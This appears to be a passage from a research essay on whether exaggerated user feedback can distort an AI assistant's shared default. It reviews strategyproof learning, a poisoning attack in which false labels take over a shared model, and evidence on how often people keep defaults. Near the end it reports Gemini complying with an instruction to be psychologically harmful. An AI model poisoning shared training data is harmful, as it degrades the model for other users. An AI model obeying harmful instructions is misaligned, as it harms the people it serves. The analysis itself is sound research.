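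The active users hardly notice, since their own models still suit them. The harm falls on users who have supplied little data, and an assistant may have many such users. This is probably the paper's most useful result for our question, because it means that even if customization works perfectly for everyone who uses it, the shared model can still be worth capturing for its effect on the other users.

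Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested it on a standard set of handwritten digits. Ten honest users each held 6,000 labeled images, and a strategic user wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. With the squared penalty, 2,000 false examples against 60,000 honest ones were enough to relabel the digits completely.

The paper does not consider that the liar's personal model learns from the same false data. His own assistant therefore becomes as extreme as his reports, unless he lies from a second account. This works much like the penalty for lying in the averaging model. If exaggerating by some amount moved his own assistant just as far, k would be 1. In that model, this value kept a self-interested contributor almost perfectly honest, but not someone who cared about a million strangers. A settings menu has no such penalty, because false ratings don't change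 the liar's own settings.

The attack works only if a user's pull on the shared model can grow without limit. A squared-distance penalty allows this, because a personal model twice as far away pulls twice as hard. If the penalty is the plain distance instead, no user pulls with a force greater than λ, however far away their model is. When each model is a single number, the plain distance makes the shared model the median of the personal ones, which is the standard defense. The attack on the digits failed when the penalty was the plain distance.

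Users can still gain by lying even when each one's pull is limited. Farhadkhani and colleagues point to earlier work showing that the geometric median, the counterpart of the median for models with many numbers, slightly rewards lying. They also show that no algorithm of this kind can guarantee a sensible shared model if half the users or more are dishonest. If a tenth are dishonest, no such algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than a ninth of the largest disagreement among the honest users. More disagreement thus leaves more room for manipulation, which is awkward because disagreement is the reason to personalize.

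To address the incentive to misreport, the companion paper *Strategyproof Learning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2021) proposes Licchavi, a system that separately limits each user's influence on every parameter, the numbers that make up a model. The paper considers users who want to change the shared model, as well as users who want to change another person's model and therefore have a stake in what others get. Licchavi is strategyproof if the misfit term splits into separate pieces, one for each parameter. In general it is only approximately strategyproof, and only when there are very many users. Honest reporting then leaves the shared model at most 1 + α times as far from a user's preferred model as the best lie would, where α depends on how people's preferences are distributed.

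Little of the mathematics carries over to large language models. The theorems rely on each user having one preferred setting of the parameters. In a deep neural network, many settings compute the same function, so a user's preferred model isn't well defined. Farhadkhani and colleagues suggest that the theory essentially applies if everything but the network's last layer stays fixed, and they report a successful attack on an image classifier in that setup. Their strategic user also sees the shared model after every update.

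ChatGPT also adapts one model to each user through personalities and standing instructions, instead of training a separate model for each. Feedback is only one of several signals in its training. So we can't conclude that one person with 2,000 false ratings could take over ChatGPT's default.

### The price of a strategyproof rule

A strategyproof rule can give tolerable results when preferences are single-peaked on a single scale, but it can give very bad ones without such restrictions. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case a strategyproof method does k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of labelers. They judge a policy, meaning a model's way of answering, by its average benefit to the labelers.

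Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting. Under this theorem, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, unless something restricts what voters may prefer. Suppose ten contributors each have a different favorite style, worth 1 to them and nothing to the other nine, while a compromise style is worth 0.99 to everyone. A rule that follows one contributor picks that person's favorite, for an average benefit of 0.1 instead of 0.99. Choosing the contributor by lottery doesn't help, since every favorite is equally bad for the other nine. A rule limited to two fixed options may exclude the compromise.

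To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It estimates a separate reward function for each labeler from that person's comparisons, along with a margin of error. Then it takes the median of these estimates across labelers for each feature, meaning a measurable property of an answer, such as its bluntness. Because the estimates are uncertain, it scores each policy by the worst median that the margins of error allow and picks the policy with the best score.

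The method is approximately strategyproof. The most a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so it takes four times as many comparisons to halve the bound. The result also gets close to the best policy when there are many labelers and each supplies a lot of data. If we ignore constants and how informative the comparisons are, the guaranteed shortfall is about

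√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. The two terms are equal when each of the k labelers makes n = k³ comparisons, so a thousand labelers would have to make a billion comparisons each. The method may do far better in practice than it is guaranteed to, but a consumer product can't rely on the guarantee.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that each labeler's comparisons cover the whole range of policies that training could produce, because a labeler who lies might push the model toward any of them. They also assume that training can set every feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for a real assistant, since making a model blunter may well make it less warm.

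In the simplest case they describe, each feature can take any value from −1 to 1. Since rewards are linear, a labeler who likes bluntness at all wants as much of it as possible. With plentiful data, the method sets each feature to the extreme the majority prefers. A labeler can't gain by overstating his liking for bluntness, because only the direction of his preference counts.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) build strategyproof rules on that principle. They too assume that people's preferences are linear in known features. One rule holds a separate vote on each pair of answers the model will have to choose between, and counts only which answer each person prefers. Another is random dictatorship, which draws one contributor at random and adopts that person's favorite model. A company doesn't have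 to hold the lottery, because a single model can have the same average effect as the random draw.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also explain that under any strategyproof rule, each contributor in effect gets their favorite model from a menu. The menu may depend on what everyone else reported, but the contributor's own report cannot add to it.

Ignoring the strength of preferences causes the same problem as in the admissions example. If a vote counts only the direction of each person's preference, the few who badly need to read about Pell Grants are outvoted.

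Neither paper includes users who customize. Both assume that a contributor's benefit depends directly on what the shared model does. If a contributor cares about other people, the benefit also depends on who stays with the shared model, and the two-peak problem can return.

Another approach takes the strength of preferences into account and charges people for their influence. *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asks contributors for probabilities instead of picks. In its example, one contributor gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.6, while all the others give it 0.2. The pooling rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the two so that they add up to 1. If everyone is honest, the first answer's pooled probability is 1/3. If the lone contributor claims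 13/15 instead of 0.6, it rises to exactly 0.6, however many people disagree.

Their remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Each contributor pays for the harm their report does to the others. The charge is the others' total distance from the pooled result, minus what that distance would be if the company had chosen the result to suit only those others.

We can apply this scheme to the five contributors of the averaging model, using squared distances and the mean as the pooled result. If one of the two who want 0.6 reports 1 while the other four stay honest, the default rises from 0.24 to 0.32, and his loss from the default falls by 0.051. But his charge rises by 0.083, so he would have done better to tell the truth. Park and colleagues proved that under this scheme honesty is always a contributor's best policy, and that the result minimizes the total distance.

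The difficulty is collecting the money. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax labelers, or that a company could adjust what it pays them. That might work for paid labelers, but it's hard to imagine a company charging its users for rating a response.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes an alternative to money in which the platform updates each worker's weight after every round to give honest workers more influence, or more pay, over the long run. This also works better for regular workers than for someone who rates one answer and never comes back.

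Park and colleagues personalize models either by learning a reward function for each person on top of shared features or by sorting people into clusters and learning a model for each cluster. But their mechanism for getting people to report preferences truthfully applies only to the single pooled model, so they don't consider a contributor who already has a personal version and still tries to change the one other people get.

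### Personal versions in a competitive market

The strongest formal result in favor of personalization comes from a model without feedback. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, AI companies have their own aims, such as getting doctors to prescribe a certain drug. They first commit to how their models will talk to users. Users then pick a provider, talk to its model and decide what to do.

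The main result assumes that each provider's interests split into separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's interests are roughly a weighted mix of the parts that concern that user. If providers can also offer each user a different version, then in equilibrium every user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the providers know. This is because a provider could win over any badly served user with a better version, without changing the versions it offers to others.

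This can fail when everybody gets the same version. In the paper's example, which has two users, each of two providers gains a little if one user learns the truth and more if the other stays ignorant. A single public version would inform both users or neither, so both providers say nothing useful. When a new user arrives, existing users keep their guarantee with personal versions but can lose it with a single version.

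The conditions have some empirical support. When the researchers treated demographic groups in American opinion surveys as users and language models as providers, a mix of providers approximated each group's interests fairly well, and the fit improved as they added providers. But the theorem also requires every user to find the best provider, hold the best possible conversation with it and act on what they learn. The model leaves out users who stay with a poor provider because switching is a nuisance, and its users can influence providers only by choosing among them.

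This result is therefore consistent with the finding that contributors can gain by exaggerating, but it suggests how that incentive could shrink. If providers gave each person a suitable version from the start, few people would depend on a shared default, so exaggerating would do little to change other people's assistants. That would be a big change from menus that users have to find themselves.

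One of the theorems shows how a single public model could do this by first asking users which version they want and then behaving accordingly. Users have no reason to lie, because their answer affects only the version they get. This is close to an active choice, a design with no default in which users must pick an option before going on. The theorem needs a stricter condition, that each provider's interests are roughly a mix of its users' interests, and the guarantee is weaker if users lose much by spending one exchange on the question.

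## Field studies of how many people keep a default

Economists' most careful tests of whether most people keep a default have used workplace pensions, because payroll records show what each employee chose and when.

### Automatic enrollment

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that changed how new employees joined its 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. From then on, the company enrolled new hires automatically and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, which is safe but grows slowly. They could leave the plan, or change the rate or the fund, at any time. Madrian and Shea compared people hired in the year after the change with people hired in the year before.

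By mid-1999, 86% of the automatically enrolled group were in the plan, compared with 49% of the earlier group, who had a year longer to sign up. About three in five participants in the automatically enrolled group had kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund. Hardly anyone in the earlier group had picked that combination, so most of those who kept it probably wouldn't have chosen it themselves.

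Beshears and colleagues reviewed 13 field studies of automatic enrollment, at employers ranging from firms with a handful of staff to the US Army. Less than a year after enrollment, between 36% and 72% of employees were still saving at the default rate. After two to five years, the range was 22% to 64%. Between 26% and 89% of participants were still entirely in the default fund at up to four years. These funds held no shares, although standard advice is to keep a substantial part of one's retirement savings in shares.

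The claim that most people keep the default is roughly right for the first year in many workplaces, but doubtful after that. A smaller share would weaken the incentive to exaggerate but need not eliminate it. In the averaging model with a penalty for lying, the contributor who exaggerated by 0.36 when 90% of users kept the default would exaggerate by 0.20 if 50% kept it, and by 0.10 if 25% did.

Some people who keep a default would have chosen the same thing anyway. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, about half of new employees would probably have joined the plan without automatic enrollment, and the default made the difference for roughly 37 in every 100. *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment in Afghanistan that randomly assigned employees to different versions of a savings account. Default enrollment raised participation by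 40 percentage points. To get the same increase without a default, an employer would have had to add 50 cents to every dollar saved.

### Organ donors on paper

The most famous evidence for the power of defaults is a 2003 chart of consent to organ donation in eleven European countries. In the four countries where donors had to register, between 4% and 28% of people had done so. In the seven where the law presumed consent, between 86% and nearly 100% counted as consenting because they hadn't registered an objection. The Netherlands, one of the four, had about 16 million people and had mailed more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but the rate didn't change.

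But people who are counted as donors because they never objected do not necessarily donate. Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, praised the research but called the psychologist Dan Ariely's presentation of the chart misleading. The researchers who compiled the chart had also looked at actual donations. After allowing for differences in transplant infrastructure, education and religion, they estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 without it. That increase of about 16% is worth having but far smaller than the gap of nearly 60 percentage points in registered consent.

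Registering as an organ donor does not always lead to a transplant. In most countries, the family makes the final decision regardless of the person's registered status. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of presumed-consent policies, concludes that the default is one factor among many and urges governments to invest in the hospitals and staff needed for organ donation.

An assistant's default works more like the pension default, since it takes effect in every chat without anyone else's approval. But a user who never opens the settings menu can still ask for a blunt answer in a single conversation, so counting people on the default settings will somewhat overstate how many get default answers.

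### Pooled estimates and the fight over nudges

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, covering about 74,000 people. Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. On balance, the default changed the outcome for roughly a quarter of people, and the rest would have ended up with the same option either way.

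The effect varied widely around the average. It was clearly positive in 46 of the comparisons and too small or uncertain to distinguish from zero in ten. In two others, people chose the option less often when it was the default. Hardly any of this variation was due to sampling error, so the effect of a particular default could be very different from the average.

Journals also tend to publish striking results, which can inflate an average. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They warn, however, that such tests are unreliable when effects vary so much between studies.

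In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed more than 400 published effects of nudges, meaning changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations before they corrected for publication bias and 0.04 afterward. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the structural average was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if there was an average effect as if there was none. The paper's title therefore overstates the case against defaults.

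Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero average to an assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, that assumption fits the data only if researchers left a large number of negative results unpublished. They may have, but the same data would appear if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired. The published estimates alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

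Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also estimated an average effect close to zero, but they were less pessimistic about defaults. Publication bias is also a problem in the broader literature. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and other measures, and the average effect fell from 0.17 to 0.06 after correction for publication bias.

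None of these averages is a forecast for chatbots. The pension studies are more useful for forecasting because they follow real employees for years and report how many kept the default, but their results also differ by a factor of two or three.

### How the effect of a default fades

Most early pension studies looked at employees who had been with a firm for a year or two. In *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, Choukhmane (2025) studied a longer period, using data from more than 100 American plans and a panel of British workers. Automatic enrollment had the usual large effect after 12 months, but after 36 months the average increase in savings was modest, because employees who had to sign up for themselves had caught up by choosing higher contribution rates later. In an earlier version of the paper, Choukhmane modeled whole careers and predicted a negligible long-run effect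 on wealth except among the lowest lifetime earners.

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, found much the same at nine American firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both. They compared about 62,000 employees hired in the year after the change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. Their full accounting put the effect on savings at 0.6% of income, whereas the older method, which used first-year savings rates and an optimistic guess about how many people accept the increases, would have put it at 2.6%.

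Part of the difference comes from employees catching up without the default. Much of the rest comes from job changes, because people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions and cashed out 42% of their balances when they went. Assistants have no equivalent, since users can't cash out the answers they have already received. Reuter, who reviewed the American evidence, adds that people finance some of the extra saving with debt.

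The effect of automatic enrollment can shrink to nothing even while an employee stays at the 3% default for a decade, because a colleague who started at zero has meanwhile moved up to 3%. The pension results therefore don't show that defaults stop mattering after three years. The argument about assistants concerns a different kind of fading, in which users who dislike the default gradually change it.

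If a provider retrains its default every four months, many of the users who would eventually have left a distorted default will still be on it when the next version arrives. The slow drift away from the default therefore does little to protect them. But the contributor's success may also last only four months, because he has to exaggerate again unless the provider trains the next version on the same ratings. Frequent retraining makes each distortion less valuable to him but gives him more chances to distort the default.

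A default that moves repeatedly in the same direction resembles automatic yearly increases in savings rates. Choi and colleagues looked at 21 savings plans with such increases and found that 43% of employees accepted the first one, 36% the second and 29% the third. If users of AI assistants behaved the same way, more of them would opt out each time a new release made the default a little gentler. But in a much larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard, acceptance fell only from 63% after one year to 60% after three. Choi and colleagues suspect that employees in their own sample were more aware of the dates of the increases. Similarly, users who don't notice that an update has changed an assistant's tone have no reason to opt out.

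British workers have accepted even larger increases. Opt-outs didn't rise significantly when the minimum default pension contribution went from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income. But leaving also meant giving up a growing employer contribution, so we can't attribute this to inertia alone. People will keep a default they dislike if leaving it means losing something else they want.

### Why people stay

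Effort is surely part of why people keep a pension default, since changing it involves forms and passwords, but defaults matter even when switching is easy. In an online experiment from the organ-donation research, 161 people were asked to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. They could change the default with one click, yet only 42% chose to be donors when the default was not to be a donor, compared with 82% when the default was to be one.

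People also put off changing a default, even when they fully intend to do it. An employee may plan to pick a better fund but keep postponing it because of what economists call present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. Blumenstock and colleagues ran further experiments to separate possible causes of the effect in Afghanistan, and concluded that present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings scenarios explained most of it. Changing an assistant's tone takes much less thought than planning for retirement.

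A default can also look like advice. If the company chose gentle answers, a user may assume that it tested the alternatives and found that gentle ones work better for people. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each default in their collection suggested a recommendation, how closely it resembled the status quo, and how much easier it was to keep than to change. Defaults rated higher on the first two measures tended to have larger effects. Ease made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much, and the coders judged it from descriptions. Jachimowicz and colleagues also cite evidence that defaults have less effect when people distrust whoever set them. A user who suspects that his assistant is gentle to keep him chatting has less reason to treat its tone as expert advice.

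People often don't know which option would be better for them. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021), two law professors, argue in *Rethinking Nudge* that the difficulty of getting information usually matters more than the mechanical effort of switching. They add that ignorance can also lead people to leave a default that would have suited them. A user who picks "Candid" because it sounds honest may like the new answers less than the old ones. If switching is easy and users are poorly informed, many could customize their assistants but few get what they want.

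### What staying costs

Economists estimate the opt-out cost by modeling people's choices and finding how large a cost would make people in the model keep the default as long as real people do. Choukhmane's estimate for pensions is about $250, whereas earlier estimates were in the thousands of dollars. The earlier studies treated a missed contribution as a lasting loss, so only a huge cost could explain why people kept the default. If employees can make up for it by saving more later, waiting a year does little damage, and a modest cost explains the same behavior.

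This reasoning applies even more strongly to an AI assistant. A user who wants blunt answers can always switch tomorrow, and waiting means only one more day of mildly annoying replies. So even if switching takes very little effort, having to make that effort now can keep him on the default for months.

When someone distorts the default, the lasting harm falls on people who keep it even though another style would suit them better. People it still suits lose nothing, and those who switch away from it spend some effort switching.

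The organ-donation experiment suggests a way to tell these groups apart, because some participants had to choose without a default. Of these, 79% chose to be donors, close to the 82% under the donor default, so that default gave people roughly what they would have picked themselves. Many people also kept the non-donor default, but it left about 37 in every 100 with a status they would not have picked. The choice was hypothetical, and some participants may have had no opinion until somebody asked. Many users probably have no opinion about their assistant's tone until asked, either, and it is hard to say whether a distorted default harms someone who has no preference.

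For people who do have a preference, the harm depends on why they stay with the default. If our user knows about the blunt style and has decided it isn't worth a minute in the menu, the gentle default bothers him less than spending that minute would, and the opposing view is right about him. If he doesn't know the style exists, we can't infer from his staying how much he loses, and the loss could be large. So the same $250 or minute may be either a real burden or a mistake, depending on the case.

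The difference also matters for choosing a good default. In the averaging model, users' ideals are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and their tolerance is 0.3. At a default of 0.5, everyone stays and ends up 0.1 from their ideal on average. At a default of 1, everyone leaves and gets exactly what they want, but has to make the effort of opting out. If that effort is a real burden of 0.3, the moderate default is clearly better. If only a tenth of it is real and the rest is procrastination, the burden is 0.03, and it would be better to have everyone choose. Asking users to choose at sign-up would do this without giving anyone a bad default first.

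*Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2022) showed that this problem is general. Observing what people do isn't enough to find the best default, because the answer also depends on how much of the apparent burden of switching should count. *Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller-Gastell, 2020) defends the simpler rule of picking the default that the fewest people leave. This rule is attractive to providers because they can count how many users leave a default.

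Counting the people who keep a default can miss the distortion at issue. In the example, everyone still keeps the default when it moves from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the average distance from people's ideals rises from 0.10 to 0.125. A contributor who stays within what people will tolerate can make the default worse for users without the provider seeing any change in its settings data.

Reuter also discusses giving different people different defaults. An employer might set a savings rate by age or income, and an assistant might guess a suitable tone from the first few messages. If the guesses were good, fewer people would keep a default that didn't suit them. But people would still be keeping a default, so contributors might have reason to influence how the system guesses.

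### When defaults lose their hold

Defaults have less effect when people have strong preferences. In Jachimowicz and colleagues' data, defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions than on environmental ones, and the researchers speculate that people hold their environmental preferences more firmly. An assistant's tone may be more like a consumer choice, but how it talks about abortion or religion probably isn't. Even so, a style menu may not give users with firm preferences on those topics an alternative to the default.

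Defaults also seem to matter less when people take longer to decide: *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that their advantage was then trivial or absent. They also move people less when those people have come to make a choice. Beshears and colleagues describe a website where Italian freelance psychologists set their pension contributions. Raising the pre-selected rate from 10% to 20% raised the average choice only from 10.2% to 11.7%. These people had gone to the site to pick a rate, much like a user who has already opened the personalization menu. People are also more likely to reject extreme defaults, as happened at the British firm with the 12% rate.

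Companies can also persuade people to leave a default. In 2010, American regulators barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday debit-card purchases unless the customer had opted in. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks, which stood to lose a lot of money, pressed customers to opt in and made it very easy. Many did, including people who overdrew often and paid heavily for it. How many people keep a default therefore depends on what the company presenting the choice wants. An AI provider that asked every new user to pick a style before the first chat could move most of them off the default in a day.

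## How many people customize software and AI assistants, and what it changes

Software designers often say that fewer than 5% of users change any settings. The figure comes from *Do users change their settings?* (2011), a blog post in which the usability researcher Spool recalls an experiment from the early days of personal computing. Spool's team asked people to find the file where Microsoft Word kept its settings and email it in. Several hundred did, and a program checked more than 150 settings in each file. More than 95% of the participants had not changed any settings.

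This is weak evidence, because Spool gives no date, exact sample size or data. If 400 people took part, the claim means that fewer than 20 had changed anything. The participants were volunteers, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since people who could find and email a configuration file were likely better with computers than most. Spool also found that programmers and designers almost always changed their settings, so the sample can't have included many of them.

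Retelling has made the figure sound more official. Pixel Envy's *Why Default Settings Should Be Right* quotes a *Guardian* article that credits the study to Microsoft researchers looking for better defaults. But in Spool's own account, his team had to ask friends at Microsoft why Word came with autosave turned off. The participants had assumed that Microsoft knew what it was doing, but a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros while he waited for real defaults that nobody ever gave him.

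*User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996) found almost the opposite among 101 registered users of WordPerfect, a rival word processor. The researchers recruited them without saying that customization was the subject, and copied their configuration files after 28 days. Ninety-two percent had customized something, making nine changes on average. More than a third had changed how often the program saved a backup, a setting much like the autosave option that nearly all of Spool's participants had left alone.

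The two teams counted different things. Page and colleagues included macros, which automate a series of steps, even when the macros came with WordPerfect. Their participants may also have been keener than average, since they had registered the program and agreed to take part, and the heaviest users customized the most. Even so, only 4% altered the menus, while 77% altered the row of shortcut buttons, which was easy to edit. The argument about exaggeration depends on how many people change the particular trait that contributors disagree about, such as bluntness, rather than how many change anything at all.

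Microsoft's *Let's Talk About Customization* has much better data, but only on one kind of change. Among about a hundred million users of Office 2003, fewer than 2% of sessions had customized toolbars or menus, and most of those involved four commands or fewer. The count excludes general preferences, so people may have customized Office in other ways.

Before Microsoft looked at these data, expert users at large companies had assured it that "everyone" customizes. When it planned a less flexible design for the next version, it received many complaints. Microsoft calculated that only 0.3% of its customers made more than a handful of changes, but those 1.35 million people were probably the ones who test early versions and write to the company.

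Many of the people who give feedback on AI assistants may have already customized their own. That would support the view that the default isn't worth fighting over, but it would also mean that the users who keep the default have the least say in what it is.

Microsoft also used customizations to improve the default, arranging the new version's commands partly around changes that users had commonly made to the old one. An AI provider could likewise move its default toward the styles that people choose. These choices are harder to fake than ratings, because anyone who picks a style they don't want has to use it. But people who customize may not want the same things as people who don't.

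### Search engines

According to Quimbee's *United States v. Google LLC*, a summary of the American antitrust case against the company, Google paid browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers more than $26 billion in 2021 under deals that made it the only preloaded default search engine. Google paid this much even though it argues that users can easily switch to a rival, much as people who think AI defaults matter little say that users can pick a blunter style from a menu.

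In August 2024, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally monopolized online search. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes the September 2025 remedy as cautious, since it limits default deals to one year but doesn't ban the payments. Both sides have appealed and, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, asked for a hearing as early as December 9. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to stop Google from sharing its search revenue with Apple and others.

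The payments are good evidence that a default can be worth fighting over even when users can change it for free. But Google earns money from the searches it gains, whereas someone who rates a chatbot's answers earns nothing if the default shifts toward what he prefers.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on how much of Google's market share comes from being the default search engine. The researchers tracked American desktop users' searches for two months, and 1,461 people stayed to the end. The table gives the main results for people who used Google at the start.

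| Group | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people which search engine they wanted and showed them how to set it | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted, and two months later Bing still had 46% of their searches |
| Paid switching | Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then made people choose | 58% switched, and a third of them chose to stay with Bing |

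Having to choose a search engine made almost no difference, so most Google users stay away from Bing because they think they prefer Google, not because of inertia. But many of those who tried Bing changed their minds. Of the people who stayed with it after the two paid weeks, 66% said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

Inertia did matter once the default had changed. Among people who kept using Bing after the two-day deal, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. Among people in the paid-switching group who took the money and then had to choose, Bing had 35% of searches two months after the start, 11 points less than in the group that the researchers left alone. As a rough estimate, then, perhaps one in ten of those who accepted the two-day deal would have gone back to Google if someone had asked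 them to choose.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that switching takes people almost no effort, but that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine. Such users would make extreme defaults more worthwhile. In the averaging model, a contributor who wanted everyone to get the bluntest possible answers did best with a default of 0.7, which produced an average style of 0.61. If 34% of users never change the default, his best default rises to about 0.9 and the average style to about 0.68. Even a default of 1, which achieved nothing before, produces an average of 0.67.

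People also don't always leave a default when they notice it has got worse. For some participants who had agreed to use Bing, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results on each page. Those people rated Bing clearly lower, but its share of their searches fell by only about 3 percentage points, which can't be distinguished from no effect, though the actual drop could have been as large as 9 points. Allcott and colleagues also quote a finding from the court case that Google could make its search significantly worse without losing much revenue.

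Users do leave a default when they know of something they like better. About 27% of the experiment's Edge users had switched from Bing, the browser's default, to Google before the study began, while only about 1% of Chrome users had switched from Google to Bing. The final sample included only about 66 Edge users, so the 27% figure is rough. Nearly everyone has tried Google, and the Edge users who stayed with Bing seemed to know what Google was like. An unfamiliar personality in ChatGPT's settings is more like Bing than Google, because most users have little idea what it would be like to use.

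This makes asking new users to choose a style at sign-up less promising. Allcott and colleagues predict that showing Chrome users a choice of search engines when they install the browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default everywhere would raise it by 39 points, but would leave the average consumer $73 a year worse off, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing. In their model, making Bing the default first and asking people to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers almost no worse off. An AI provider could let people try a few styles for a week each before asking them to choose.

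The experiment suggests that a default can change what people like, which is another reason to fight over it. If a contributor believes that others would prefer blunt answers once they got used to them, he needs the default to stay blunt only long enough for that to happen. He might be right, and then the people whose default he distorted would end up happier.

These results come from desktop users who take online surveys and were younger and better educated than Americans overall. Switching may be harder on phones. Kandula and colleagues designed a similar experiment for iPhones, in which some participants run a shortcut that automatically changes their default search engine and others choose one from a list.

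### Choosing a model in ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model, a slower kind that works through a problem before answering. Until then, ChatGPT users had to pick such a model from a menu. A few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted these figures and took them to show how few people had used the menu.

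That is probably right about free users, but the figures count daily use, and many more people may have used the menu occasionally. If everyone who used reasoning models did so one day a week, and 7% of subscribers used them each day, 49% would have used them over the week. OpenAI also limited how often people could use these models, and some users who knew about them may have preferred a quick answer. Curiosity in launch week may explain part of the rise afterward.

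The figures are also limited to which model people used, which may not reflect how much they care about tone. Counting the people who have picked a personality or written standing instructions would better test the premise that most users keep the default.

A provider can change what all these people get without any of them changing a setting. In August 2026, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the default for everyone on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, according to its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT had a billion weekly users across all plans. OpenAI gave no separate figure for these two, but even a tenth of the total would be 100 million people.

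At the same time, OpenAI updated the model for the more expensive Plus and Pro plans to give more direct answers and to correct users when agreeing wouldn't help them. Subscribers who wanted blunter answers may therefore have got them without customizing anything. The update also added a slider that controls how much thought goes into an answer, but OpenAI wanted the tone to stay the same at every setting.

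Some users customize because a default has changed. Page and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one of the three most common reasons for customizing software was to make a new version work like the old one. Others demand the old default back, as users did in the campaign over GPT-4o.

### How well a chosen style lasts

In the averaging model, users who customize get exactly the style they want. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) tested whether a chosen style lasts through a long conversation. The researchers had a language model write 100 scripts about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health, each with 100 messages from an imaginary user. Three assistant models then answered every script in their default style, in a sarcastic style and in a cold, machinelike style.

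Another language model scored the resulting 90,000 replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as empathy and rudeness. The researchers calculated how far each style was from the same model's default at the same point in the same script. The table gives the average distances.

| Model | Cold style, early | Cold style, late | Sarcastic style, early | Sarcastic style, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
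| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 3.80 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 1.12 |

In all three models, the cold style drifted back toward the default but kept between 72% and 85% of its original distance from it. The drift was about twice as large in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment. Sarcasm faded much more in two of the models but stayed almost unchanged in Gemini. Drift is therefore not inevitable, and a provider that wanted chosen styles to last could probably reduce it. In a separate test, however, Gemini was also the only one of the three to follow an instruction to be psychologically harmful, and it did so in all 100 trials.

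These results may overstate the problem for real users. The imaginary users followed a script, so they never complained that the assistant was getting warmer and never repeated what they wanted. Few real chats go on for 100 messages. All three models are also well behind today's best. DeepSeek-V3, one of the three, was also the judge. It agreed closely with human raters about empathy but only moderately about how humanlike a reply seemed.

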